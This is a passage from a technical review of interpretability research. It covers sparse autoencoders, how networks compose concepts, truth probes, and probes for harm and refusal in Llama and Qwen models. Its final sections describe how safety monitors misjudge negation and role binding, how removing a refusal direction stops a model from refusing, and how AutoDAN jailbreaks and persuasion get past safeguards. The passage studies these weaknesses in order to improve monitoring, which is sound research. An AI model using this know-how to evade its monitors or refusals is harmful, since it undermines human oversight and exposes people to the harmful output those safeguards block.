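A composite unit adds or subtracts a few of these squares. Suppose each square is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Then, as with a linear probe, adding two squares and setting the threshold at 1.5 gives a detector for "w₁ and w₂". The first square minus the second is positive only for "w₁ and not w₂". Researchers can read the parts of each composite directly from its weights, without a second autoencoder.

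Composite units reconstructed the activations of a small Qwen 3.5 model better than atomic ones did, and most needed no more than about five dimensions. But better reconstruction didn't show which units are the right ones. When Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual units matched by 15% to 50%, while the regions of activation space that the autoencoders covered as a whole matched by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The team suggests asking which decomposition people can interpret rather than which one is true.

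Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, try to define the right units mathematically. They require that each activation be a sum of at most K units, and that the units be different enough for the sum to be unambiguous. If μ is the greatest similarity between any two units, the condition is

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

With K = 10, for example, the similarity between any two units must be below 1/19, which ensures that no activation has two different decompositions into ten or fewer of these units. Hu and colleagues call units that meet the condition representational atoms, and they score a dictionary on fidelity (how well it reconstructs the activations) and stability (how nearly it meets the condition). Their own type of SAE, whose units can have negative as well as positive outputs, had the highest average on both scores in all eight settings they tested. Its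 stability was always above 98%.

Stability here is unrelated to whether two training runs find the same units. More than one dictionary can also meet the condition. In the blue-square example, the six parts have K = 2, so their similarity must be below 1/3, and it is 0. The nine combinations have K = 1, so their similarity must be below 1, and the highest is 0.5, between pairs such as "blue square" and "blue circle". Both dictionaries pass, so the definition doesn't determine whether the atoms are colours and shapes or coloured shapes.

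Hu and colleagues compared the atoms they found with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using a set of small units of meaning. Only about 1% of these meanings corresponded to a single atom, and most took more than six. Groups of atoms were bound to have some advantage, because the researchers searched for whichever group fit best. The groups fit better mostly because they covered more of a meaning's members, as if the atoms were joined by "or". So a concept that people treat as basic may be disjunctive in the network's terms.

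### How a network can compute "and"

Another way to find out what a network combines is to look at its weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks compute Boolean expressions, which are built from "and", "or" and "not", by feature-channel coding. To compute "x and y", the network connects both inputs to the same group of neurons, called a code. Each neuron in the code computes

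ReLU(x + y − b)

With b = 1, this is the formula for "and" given earlier. Other pairs of inputs use some of the same neurons, so each neuron is polysemantic, but the code as a whole identifies the pair.

The team trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to answer yes when at least one of eight pairs of inputs was complete. Inputs 3 and 11 formed one pair, and both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which made up that pair's code. Neuron 4 was also part of the codes for three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 did not form a pair, and their codes shared only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal. Another neuron, which had a negative effect on the answer, helped cancel that signal.

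Eight neurons, one for each pair, would have been enough. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produced overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes that give each pair its own neuron. The researchers could nearly always work out the eight pairs from the first layer's weights alone, provided the network had seen enough training examples. These results come from small networks that learned Boolean formulas and may not carry over to language models.

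An SAE unit for "3 and 11" would combine two inputs, but it would be correct because the network computes this combination as a separate step and its answer depends on complete pairs. Splitting the unit into "3" and "11" would give a less accurate description of the network.

### Whether some features are basic

It may seem, then, that there is a fact about which features are basic in a network, namely the ones its computations use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, defends a view like this. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. SAEs are likely to find features of the activations.

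A network that draws coloured shapes might have some later neurons that control paint mixing and depend only on colour, and others that control the brush and depend only on shape. Nothing in this network would depend specifically on the combination of blue and square. A second network could have the same activations at an early layer, but also have a later neuron that triggers a bell only for blue squares. An SAE trained on the early layer would be the same for both networks.

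To tell them apart, researchers can change the activations at the early layer and measure the effect f on each later neuron:

f(blue square) − f(blue circle) − f(red square) + f(red circle)

If colour and shape contribute separately, the result is zero. For instance, a neuron that responds with 5, 3, 3 and 1 gives 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. The bell neuron gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Real networks contain many small interactions with no evident use, so they will rarely give exact zeros, and whether colour and shape contribute separately will often be a matter of degree.

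Sparsity is a poor substitute for such a test. The discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* points out that representing parts sometimes takes fewer active units than representing compounds. Suppose three features from each of two groups are present at once. Six units are active if each feature has its own unit, but nine are active if each pair across the groups does. An SAE would then tend to find the parts, even though the model might use the pairs.

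A critic in the same discussion argued that SAE units can be useful even if they break features down differently from the model. The authors replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but leave all the interpretation still to do. The critic answered that SAE units, unlike raw neurons, could at least show which human concepts a model represents, and said the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" didn't matter. On this view, a model doesn't think in human concepts, and the researcher's job is to translate. If red things are always squares or circles, then adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red", so nothing is lost.

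Goodman's point about "grue" and "bleen" also counts against an absolute list of basic features. Someone who starts with colours and shapes will call "blue square" a compound, but someone who starts with coloured shapes will define "blue" as the disjunction "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle". Hu and colleagues add a mathematical argument. If a layer's activation space is stretched or skewed and the next layer is adjusted to compensate, the network behaves exactly as before, so the angles between features can't show by themselves which ones are basic.

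These arguments do not affect the test with f, because the bell rings only for blue squares whatever vocabulary or coordinates the researcher chooses. So there does seem to be a fact about what a given step of a network depends on. But this may differ from step to step, and a network that mixes paint in one layer and rings a bell in another has no single list of basic features. Which description to use then depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to check a network's behaviour case by case may reasonably prefer nine coloured shapes to six parts, even if the network uses the parts.

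For a monitor, the choice between a dictionary of parts and a dictionary of combinations matters most when a new combination appears. Suppose the network stores colour and shape separately, and the SAE's training data included every coloured shape except green triangles. A dictionary of parts represents a green triangle correctly, because it has learned "green" and "triangle" from other pictures. A dictionary of the eight familiar combinations can't represent one exactly, because that would require subtraction (for example, "green circle" plus "blue triangle" minus "blue circle"), and an ordinary SAE unit can't have a negative output. Its closest approximation is a blend of the four nearest combinations, with green at two-thirds strength and red and blue at one-third each. Similarly, a dictionary with units for "fraud in English" and "weapons in French" may have nothing suitable for fraud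 in French.

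## How networks combine concepts, compared with logic

A dictionary of parts can represent a green triangle even if green triangles were absent from its training data, because adding "green" and "triangle" gives the right point in activation space. Logic also handles new combinations, but it meets a stricter standard. The truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole, regardless of what the parts are about or what the surrounding text says, and "A and B" can itself be part of a longer statement, such as "not (A and B), or C".

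Adding vectors guarantees much less than logic does. A feature can be strong or faint, so the sum also varies in degree, and the same word can contribute a different vector in a different sentence. Addition also ignores order. Suppose a network stores "Mary" as (1, 0, 0), "loves" as (0, 1, 0) and "John" as (0, 0, 1). "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" then both add up to (1, 1, 1).

### The 1988 challenge

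In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosophers Fodor and Pylyshyn used this kind of problem to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. The older view that thinking works by manipulating symbols can explain this. If thoughts are built like sentences, their meaning depends on the meaning and arrangement of their parts, and the same parts are available for both thoughts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* adds that irrelevant words should make no difference, so the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

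*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If neural networks can't explain why thought is systematic, they are an inadequate theory of it. If they explain it by building sentence-like symbols out of neurons, they are only a new way to implement the old theory.

A network can keep track of order by giving each role its own numbers. Suppose the first two numbers represent whether Mary or John does the loving, and the last two represent which of them is loved. "Mary loves John" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and "John loves Mary" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, credit Paul Smolensky with first proposing in 1990 that networks could use perpendicular vectors to tie things to their roles. However, "Mary" then no longer has a single direction. A probe for sentences about Mary has to add the first and third numbers, which makes it a detector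 for "Mary loves or Mary is loved".

Current language models easily tell the two sentences apart, so the challenge is no longer evidence that networks can't do this. But a monitor usually has access to much less than the whole computation. It may apply a linear probe to a single activation, and the probe can't always extract what the model can work out.

### Pet fish

People don't always combine concepts as logic does, either. The psychologist Hampton (2017) discusses the standard example, "pet fish". A goldfish or a guppy is a typical pet fish, but it has little in common with typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or with typical fish, such as cod and trout.

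Logic still gets membership right, since every pet fish is a pet and a fish, but it doesn't explain typicality. Suppose people rate a guppy at 0.4 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. A common rule for combining degrees gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' ratings, which is 0.4 here. Adding the ratings gives the correct 0.9, but only by luck. The same method would rate a dog, at 1 as a pet and 0 as a fish, as a better pet fish than the guppy, with a total of 1.

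Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, argue from such cases that concepts can't be prototypes (mental summaries of typical members), because prototypes fail to combine properly even in trivial examples. The guppy may be a poor example, since people in three experiments did not rate guppies and goldfish as more typical of pet fish than of fish. Other combinations do seem to show the effect.

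A detector's score is more like a measure of how typical an example is than of whether it belongs to the category. A short note that asks a colleague to "confirm your login" may be a weak example of both content creation and a request for personal data, but a typical example of phishing. A monitor that combined the two middling scores by taking the lower one would rank the note below many harmless messages.

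### When new combinations require addition

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, assume that a network handles new combinations of concepts and ask what its activations must then look like. The networks they study turn each picture into an embedding, a single list of numbers, and linear probes read concepts such as shape and colour from it. The probes' training pictures cover only some of the possible combinations.

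The team sets three requirements. Divisibility means that for every combination of values, such as green and triangle, the probes assign some region of the embedding space to that combination. Transferability means that the probes classify every combination correctly, including those absent from their training pictures, whichever acceptable training set the developer used. Stability means that probes trained on different acceptable sets give the same probabilities for every picture. If one probe gives a 90% probability that a picture shows a cat, a probe trained on a different acceptable set of combinations should also give 90%.

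The main result is a proof that, under certain conditions, these requirements allow only one geometry. The proof assumes that each concept has two values, the probes are linear, and training uses gradient descent (many small adjustments that reduce errors) with a cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. With k concepts, the acceptable training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets made up of one starting combination and the k others that each differ from it in one concept. For six concepts, each set has 33 of the 64 combinations under the first definition and seven under the second.

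Under these conditions, the embedding z of every picture must be a sum with one vector for each concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Each u depends only on the value of its own concept. The change in u from one value to the other must also be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. Conversely, any embedding with this geometry meets all three requirements in this setting.

A small example shows why addition alone isn't enough. The table gives two possible layouts for pictures of dogs and cats, indoors and outdoors.

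| Picture | Perpendicular layout | Slanted layout |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat indoors | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog outdoors | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cat outdoors | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Both layouts are additive. Replacing a dog with a cat always adds (1, 0), and going outdoors always adds (0, 1) in the perpendicular layout and (1, 1) in the slanted one. If a developer trains a cat probe on every kind of picture except dogs outdoors, the boundary with the widest gap in both layouts is where the first number equals 0.5. The probe then classifies dogs outdoors correctly in the perpendicular layout, where their first number is 0, but misclassifies them as cats in the slanted layout, where it is 1.

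The slanted layout has a correct boundary, because the first number minus the second is 0 for every dog and 1 for every cat, but training finds it with only two of the four possible sets of three pictures. The proof also relies on gradient descent eventually converging to the boundary with the widest gap. The probes agree across training sets only if moving the animal outdoors never brings it closer to that boundary.

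Additive embeddings also need fewer dimensions, for the same reason that a dictionary of parts needs fewer units than a dictionary of combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. However, a purely additive embedding contains no interactions between concepts, so a linear probe cannot read an exclusive or from it.

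### Measurements on image networks

The team tested how close real networks come to this ideal in three families of image networks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned pictures, and DINO learned from pictures alone. The test pictures came mainly from collections that vary several concepts systematically, such as dSprites, which varies shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour.

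The researchers estimated the vector for each value, such as "square", by averaging the embeddings of all pictures with that value. They then checked how well sums of these vectors matched the embeddings of individual pictures, considering only the directions that the probes used.

| Measurement | Trained networks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that the sums explain | 40% to 60% | 12% to 42% for a random baseline |
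| Average similarity between directions of different concepts (0 is perpendicular) | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 for an untrained network |

The networks therefore partly fit the predicted geometry. Directions for different concepts are close to perpendicular, but adding them together leaves around half of the variation unexplained. The team trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. In all three collections, the probes did better on networks with more additive embeddings.

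This correlation fits the theory but doesn't show that additivity causes the better results, since a generally better network might do well on both measures. The proof also assumes perfect agreement between probes, which no real network achieves. It considers a fixed network whose probes are retrained many times, whereas developers usually train a network once. The proof does show that anyone who wants simple probes to work on every new combination has good reason to want concepts whose representations add together and are at right angles to each other.

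### A cat on a person

Even a perfectly additive embedding would leave out how the concepts are related. A picture of a cat on a person and a picture of a person on a cat both contain a cat and a person. If those are the only concepts in the sum, the two pictures have the same embedding. Probes for "cat" and "person" correctly detect both in each picture, but no probe, however complex, can detect which is on top.

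This is called a loss of binding, because the sum no longer ties each thing to its role or attributes. A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same parts as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts can't capture how attributes belong to objects or how objects are arranged. Their theory requires only that a network can identify which basic concepts are present.

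The remedy that worked for Mary and John also works here. If the concepts are "what is on top" and "what is underneath", each with the values "cat" and "person", the two pictures differ in both concepts, so addition gives them different representations. This requires that someone included those concepts or that training produced them. Some of the variation that addition failed to explain in real networks may be information of this kind, though the measurements don't show that.

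Binding matters for safety because many harms depend on who does what to whom. "I keep threatening my ex" and "my ex keeps threatening me" mention the same people and the same act, but the first may warrant intervention against the user, while in the second the user needs help. A monitor that only adds up separate scores for "threat", "user" and "former partner" will not distinguish the two sentences, although a language model's activation at the end of each sentence may well do so.

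### Truth probes and compound statements

Truth is a good test of whether networks follow logic, because logic defines exactly how the truth of a compound statement depends on its parts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on simple statements about six topics, then applied them to statements joined by "and" or "or". The compound statements used facts already covered in training. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, the probes beat chance on both kinds, but they did noticeably better on "and" statements than on "or" statements for three topics: animal classes, symbols of chemical elements, and Spanish translations. The team suggests that the model has more trouble interpreting "or" statements.

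A probe could beat chance here without much logic, just by counting the true parts of a statement. True conjunctions have two true parts, and false ones have one or none. True disjunctions have one or two, and false ones have none. Counting would therefore rank every true statement above every false one within each group, for an AUROC of 1 on both. But it couldn't distinguish true from false statements with one true part, which are false if the word is "and" and true if the word is "or". A test that mixed the two groups would only partly reveal this problem, because counting would still achieve an AUROC of 0.875 if all cases were equally common. On the three topics with weaker results for disjunctions, the real probes evidently did worse than counting would.

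Negation is harder because "not" has to reverse the answer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model tested. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes.

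The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair, with an AUROC close to 0.

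A probe with accuracy near 0 on negated statements uses as much information as one with accuracy near 1. The early layers probably represent whether the city and the country match, but have not yet combined this with "not", so the probe gives "Paris is not in France" a high truth score. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements began to work on negated ones too.

Poulis and colleagues tracked this change by comparing two directions, one whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not" and one whose meaning stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. They were roughly equal by layer 12, and the stable direction accounted for more in later layers. Bao and colleagues took their readings from Llama-3.1-8B at about the depth where the two were equal, so some of the failures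 they attributed to the model may come from the choice of layer.

A safety probe on an early layer might make the same kind of mistake. It could flag "I would never help anyone build a bomb" because the sentence contains everything the probe detects, and the network may not have processed the effect of "never" by that layer.

### Longer combinations and other contexts

Logical rules apply no matter how many statements are combined, but a truth probe trained on short combinations can fail on longer ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. In logic, this is a long combination of five simple statements using "and", "or" and "not". At layer 25, probes trained on simple statements still worked on conjunctions of two facts, but did much worse on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities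 reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the model did represent the truth of the longer statements to some extent, but not along the same direction. Problems began with lists of three. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of logical complexity from that of sentence length.

Context also changed the truth direction, although in logic a question placed before a statement doesn't affect whether it is true. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers when it was there. But adding the question also let a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" classify simple factual statements,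 negations and conjunctions perfectly. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements and then uses it on conversations changes the context in a similar way, and should expect the direction to move.

### Good predictions, wrong rules

A model can also use a composite concept without being able to describe it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave language models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The rule used up to four attributes and combined its conditions with "and", "or", or "m of K", which requires at least m of K conditions to hold. A 2-of-3 rule, for example, might apply when at least two of these are true: the first attribute is high, the third is low, and the sixth is not medium. The researchers made sure that only one possible rule fit the examples.

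The four models, of 24 to 72 billion parameters, labelled new examples correctly 67% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers asked the models for the rule and applied it to the same kind of examples, the stated rule was right only 50% to 63% of the time. No model named exactly the relevant attributes. The models typically listed about seven, nearly all the attributes in the examples.

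Predictions were about equally good for all three kinds of rule. One possible reason is that a sum with a suitable threshold can handle "m of K" as well as "and" and "or". The models may have used something similar, but the experiment didn't look inside them.

The models had more trouble stating the rule. When the researchers told them which attributes were relevant, they recovered between 19% and 84% of the "and" rules, but none of the others. When the researchers also told them which levels counted, they recovered at least 81% of the "or" rules. That figure fell to between 0% and 38% when the researchers added one wrong level to each condition.

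Training can close the gap. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both to state "m of K" rules and to label examples. The trained model recovered 97% of new rules of that kind and labelled 98% of examples correctly. It did about as well on "and" and "or" rules, which it had not trained on. Without this training, though, a model's explanation of a composite category is a poor guide to the category it uses.

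### Answers joined by "and", "or" and "neither"

Models have particular trouble when they must judge the parts and combine them in one step. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions whose options each join two answers. For example, if the question is what to use on a whiteboard, "a marker and a dry-erase pen" is right and "a marker and chalk" is wrong. Other questions use "or" or "neither … nor", and some mix all three.

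Instead of asking directly, they ask the model about each answer separately. The model compares the claim that you would use chalk with the claim that you wouldn't, and its relative preference becomes a score. A separate program then looks for the best-supported way to label all the answers "right" or "wrong", given the rules of logic and the fact that exactly one option is correct. The model never sees a compound option. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about short texts. Random guessing would score about 25.

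| Options joined by | Asking directly, with step-by-step reasoning | Scoring the parts |
|---|---|---|
| And | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Or | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| Neither … nor | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| A mixture | 39.2 | 72.1 |

The overall score on a second set of questions, about common sense, rose from 48.3 to 77.0. Psychologists expect a similar order of difficulty in people, who also find "and" easier than "or" and struggle most when negation is added.

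The result for "neither … nor" is worse than guessing. The model seems to pick options that contain good answers instead of the one with two bad answers. Early truth probes similarly missed the effect of "not". The model evidently had enough information about the individual answers, because a program that combined the same information scored 73.4. Four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. None of them is among the leading models of 2026, which may handle negation better.

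A small part of the gain comes from knowing that exactly one option is correct, which lets the program overrule a doubtful judgement. A monitor doesn't have this constraint. When Junias and Pacheco combined the scores without it, the results were 2.5 to 3.6 points lower.

### Predicting which combinations fail

Testing every combination of concepts is usually impossible, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones a network will get wrong. Lu and colleagues propose a score based on the angles between the concepts' directions. If two directions are close together, activity along one looks like activity along the other, and later layers may confuse them. The interference score for a combination is

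CI = max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here n is the number of directions, and a₁ to aₙ are the directions. The sum runs over every j other than i, and cos is the cosine similarity with its sign ignored. The score is the largest total similarity between any one direction and all the others, divided by the number of directions. Suppose three directions have pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. Three perpendicular directions would score 0.

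The score needs only examples of the separate concepts, so the researchers could get a prediction without running the combined question. For "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they recorded one activation for the question of who wrote *1984* and another for the question of when George Orwell was born. They subtracted the average activation for each broad type of question, because these averages would otherwise dominate the angles.

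The predictions held in three settings. Small networks trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", made more errors on commands with higher interference scores. The second setting was two-step questions like the one about Orwell, limited to those for which Llama-3.2-3B could answer both steps separately. When the team grouped these questions by interference score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855. The third setting was recall of facts in different languages. One part was the fact, taken from an English question, and the other was a set of directions typical of the language. The score beat a simple baseline for every language and model except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. That model's training included a lot of Chinese, so it may store facts in Chinese directly and have nothing to combine.

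The score predicts any single failure less well than the correlation for groups of questions suggests. Perpendicular directions are also not strictly necessary, because a good enough decoder can separate directions that lie close together if few features are active and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks are too noisy for that, and their results suggest that they are right in these cases. The score could help to choose which pairs of harm and language to test a monitor on first, such as fraud in Thai or weapons in Finnish, but nobody has yet shown that it works for safety concepts.

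### When separate scores are enough

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) examines when diffusion models can combine separate scores without error. These models create a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the system can push the unfinished picture towards a property such as "red". The team worked out when the system can calculate the right push for a combination, such as "red or yellow", from the probabilities and pushes for its parts.

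Let p be the probability that the finished picture will have property A, given the unfinished one, and let q be the same for property B.

| Combination | Probability | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − p | Always |
| A and B | p × q | A and B are independent |
| A or B | p + q − p × q | A and B are independent |
| A or B | p + q | A and B never occur together |

Independence here is conditional on the unfinished picture. Given that picture, learning that A will be present does not change the probability that B will be.

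For "and", when the two properties are independent, the correct push is exactly the sum of the two separate pushes, because multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms. Addition is also the natural operation for a network. For "or", the correct push is a weighted average of the two pushes, and the weights change with the picture. If a picture is already turning red, with a probability of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for yellow, the push toward red gets nine-tenths of the weight.

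Earlier methods gave both parts of an "or" fixed, equal weights. A typical failure was producing orange for "red or yellow". On a collection of simple three-dimensional scenes, fixed weights satisfied "or" requests for mutually exclusive properties 63.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the new rules. For random requests with five "and" or "or" operators, the figures were 57.9% and 87.6%. Both methods scored 82.4% on plain "and" requests, because both add the parts together.

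The rules also cover strictly nested properties, meaning that for any two, either one implies the other or they exclude each other. "Phishing", "fraud" and "weapons" would form such a family if all phishing were fraud and no request involved both fraud and weapons. Any combination can then be rewritten as a choice between pieces that never overlap, so their probabilities add exactly. For example, "fraud" becomes "phishing, or fraud that isn't phishing". The rules cover independent groups of properties too, such as colour and shape, if each thing has exactly one value from each group.

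Outside these cases, accurate scores for the parts can still give a wrong answer for the whole. Suppose a phishing monitor gives each of 1,000 requests a score of 0.3 for content creation and 0.2 for a request for personal data. If both scores are perfectly calibrated, 300 of the requests involve content creation and 200 involve personal data, but the number that involve both depends on how the two are related.

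| Relation between the parts | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 440 |
| Never together | 0 | 500 |
| Personal data only with content creation | 200 | 300 |
| Often together | 150 | 350 |

Suppose the last row is the true one. A monitor that multiplies the scores gets 0.06, so with a threshold of 0.1 it flags none of the 1,000 requests, including the 150 that have both parts. The correct probability, 0.15, would have raised the alarm. Calibrating the detectors for the parts better wouldn't help, because both are already perfectly calibrated.

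The error disappears when every detector score is 0 or 1, because the scores for the parts then determine whether the combination is present, as in logic. When scores fall between 0 and 1, a developer also needs to know how often the parts occur together among requests with similar scores, and measuring that requires labelled examples of the combination itself.

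## Whether "harmful" and "deceptive" are single concepts inside language models

Safety teams most want to detect harm and deception, which are composite in different ways. A request is harmful if it falls into any one of many categories, whereas deception usually requires several conditions at once. A typical lie, for example, is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A language model might still represent either concept with a single variable.

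### Fifty-five probes for harm

If a model has one variable for harm, probes trained on different kinds of harm should point in roughly the same direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, another version of the subconcept probing work mentioned earlier. (This is McNair Shah, not Rohin Shah, who suggested the XOR experiments.) They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for one kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. Each probe was trained on ten prompts with its kind of harm and ten ordinary instructions. On test data from the same sources, the probes classified about 90% of prompts correctly.

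The team then calculated how many perpendicular directions it takes to describe all 55 weight vectors. Let σ₁² be the sum of the vectors' squared lengths along the direction that captures the most, σ₂² the sum along the next best perpendicular direction, and so on. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The team found an effective rank of 1 at every layer except the second to last. For comparison, 55 perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53.

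Without steering, 89% of Llama's responses to 100 harmful requests were safe. Strong enough steering along this main direction made all of them safe, but slightly lowered its accuracy on exam questions. Steering also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, a program that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, steering made harmful responses rarer, but AutoDAN still succeeded every time.

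Removing this direction slightly raised Llama's share of safe responses, to 91%, and removing all 55 directions gave the same result. If Llama relied on the direction to recognise harmful requests, removing it should have made the model more likely to help with them. So although a strong push along the direction affects behaviour, it is unclear whether the model normally uses it to recognise harm.

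The choice of harmless examples makes the low rank hard to interpret. All 55 probes compared questions from one collection with a few instructions from another, so they may all have learned the difference between the collections. Suppose the collections differ by 5 units along a style direction, and each kind of harm adds 1 unit along its own perpendicular direction. Each probe's weight vector then has a squared length of 5² + 1² = 26, of which 25 comes from style. The style direction accounts for about 96% of the total squared length, even though this hypothetical network has no shared feature for harm.

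Some other results fit this explanation. Probes for weapons and data theft gave their highest scores to several of the same words, including "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". When the team grouped the probes by their weights, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance, so the differences between probes may be mostly noise. The combined detector also averaged only 65% accuracy on school maths problems and harmful requests from a different collection.

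### Recognising harm and refusing it

A shared direction could also reflect how the model responds to harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse all of these requests, so they share a response even if they share nothing else. *HARC* (2026) describes how researchers find a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, both measured just before the model starts its answer. Removing this direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

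In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the full prompt, which includes the markers that the chat software adds after the request. Activations for harmful requests tended to cluster at the end of the request, whether or not the model refused them, while activations for refused requests tended to cluster at the end of the prompt, whether or not the requests were harmful.

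The average difference at the end of the request gives a harm direction. To test it, Zhao and colleagues told a model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a second example, the user wants to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce words of refusal without a judgement that anything is harmful. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a similarity of only about 0.1.

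Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions can vary from one kind of harm to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. So a probe trained on some kinds of harm may catch a new kind only because the model is about to refuse it. Such a probe would be least useful when a cleverly worded request has persuaded the model to comply. But a detector that used Qwen2's representation of harm was right on 75% of requests that had used persuasion to get past the model's safeguards, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text.

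### What each kind of harm adds

The part of a harm direction that is specific to one kind of harm might represent harm or only the subject, such as drugs or money. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, using three models from 2024 and 11 categories of harm, which cover the same 55 kinds that Shah and colleagues used. They paired harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and form, which avoids the problem of mismatched collections. In one pair, both prompts are requests for help with a secret indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for tomatoes.

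For each category, the team calculated a vector v, the average difference between the harmful and harmless activations. They calculated a general harm vector in the same way from pairs drawn from all the categories. Let u be this general vector, scaled to a length of 1. The part of v that is specific to the category is then

remainder = v − (v·u)u

For example, suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1). Then v·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the shared part is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from v leaves a remainder of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u.

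The researchers added each remainder to the activations for 100 harmless instructions and asked the models Zhao's question about harm.

| Increase in "Certainly" answers | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or none | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

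The order of the categories was largely the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. The models differed more in which remainders caused refusals, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals for only 1.0% of the instructions. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points but caused refusals for 7.1%. These results support Zhao's distinction between recognising harm and refusing.

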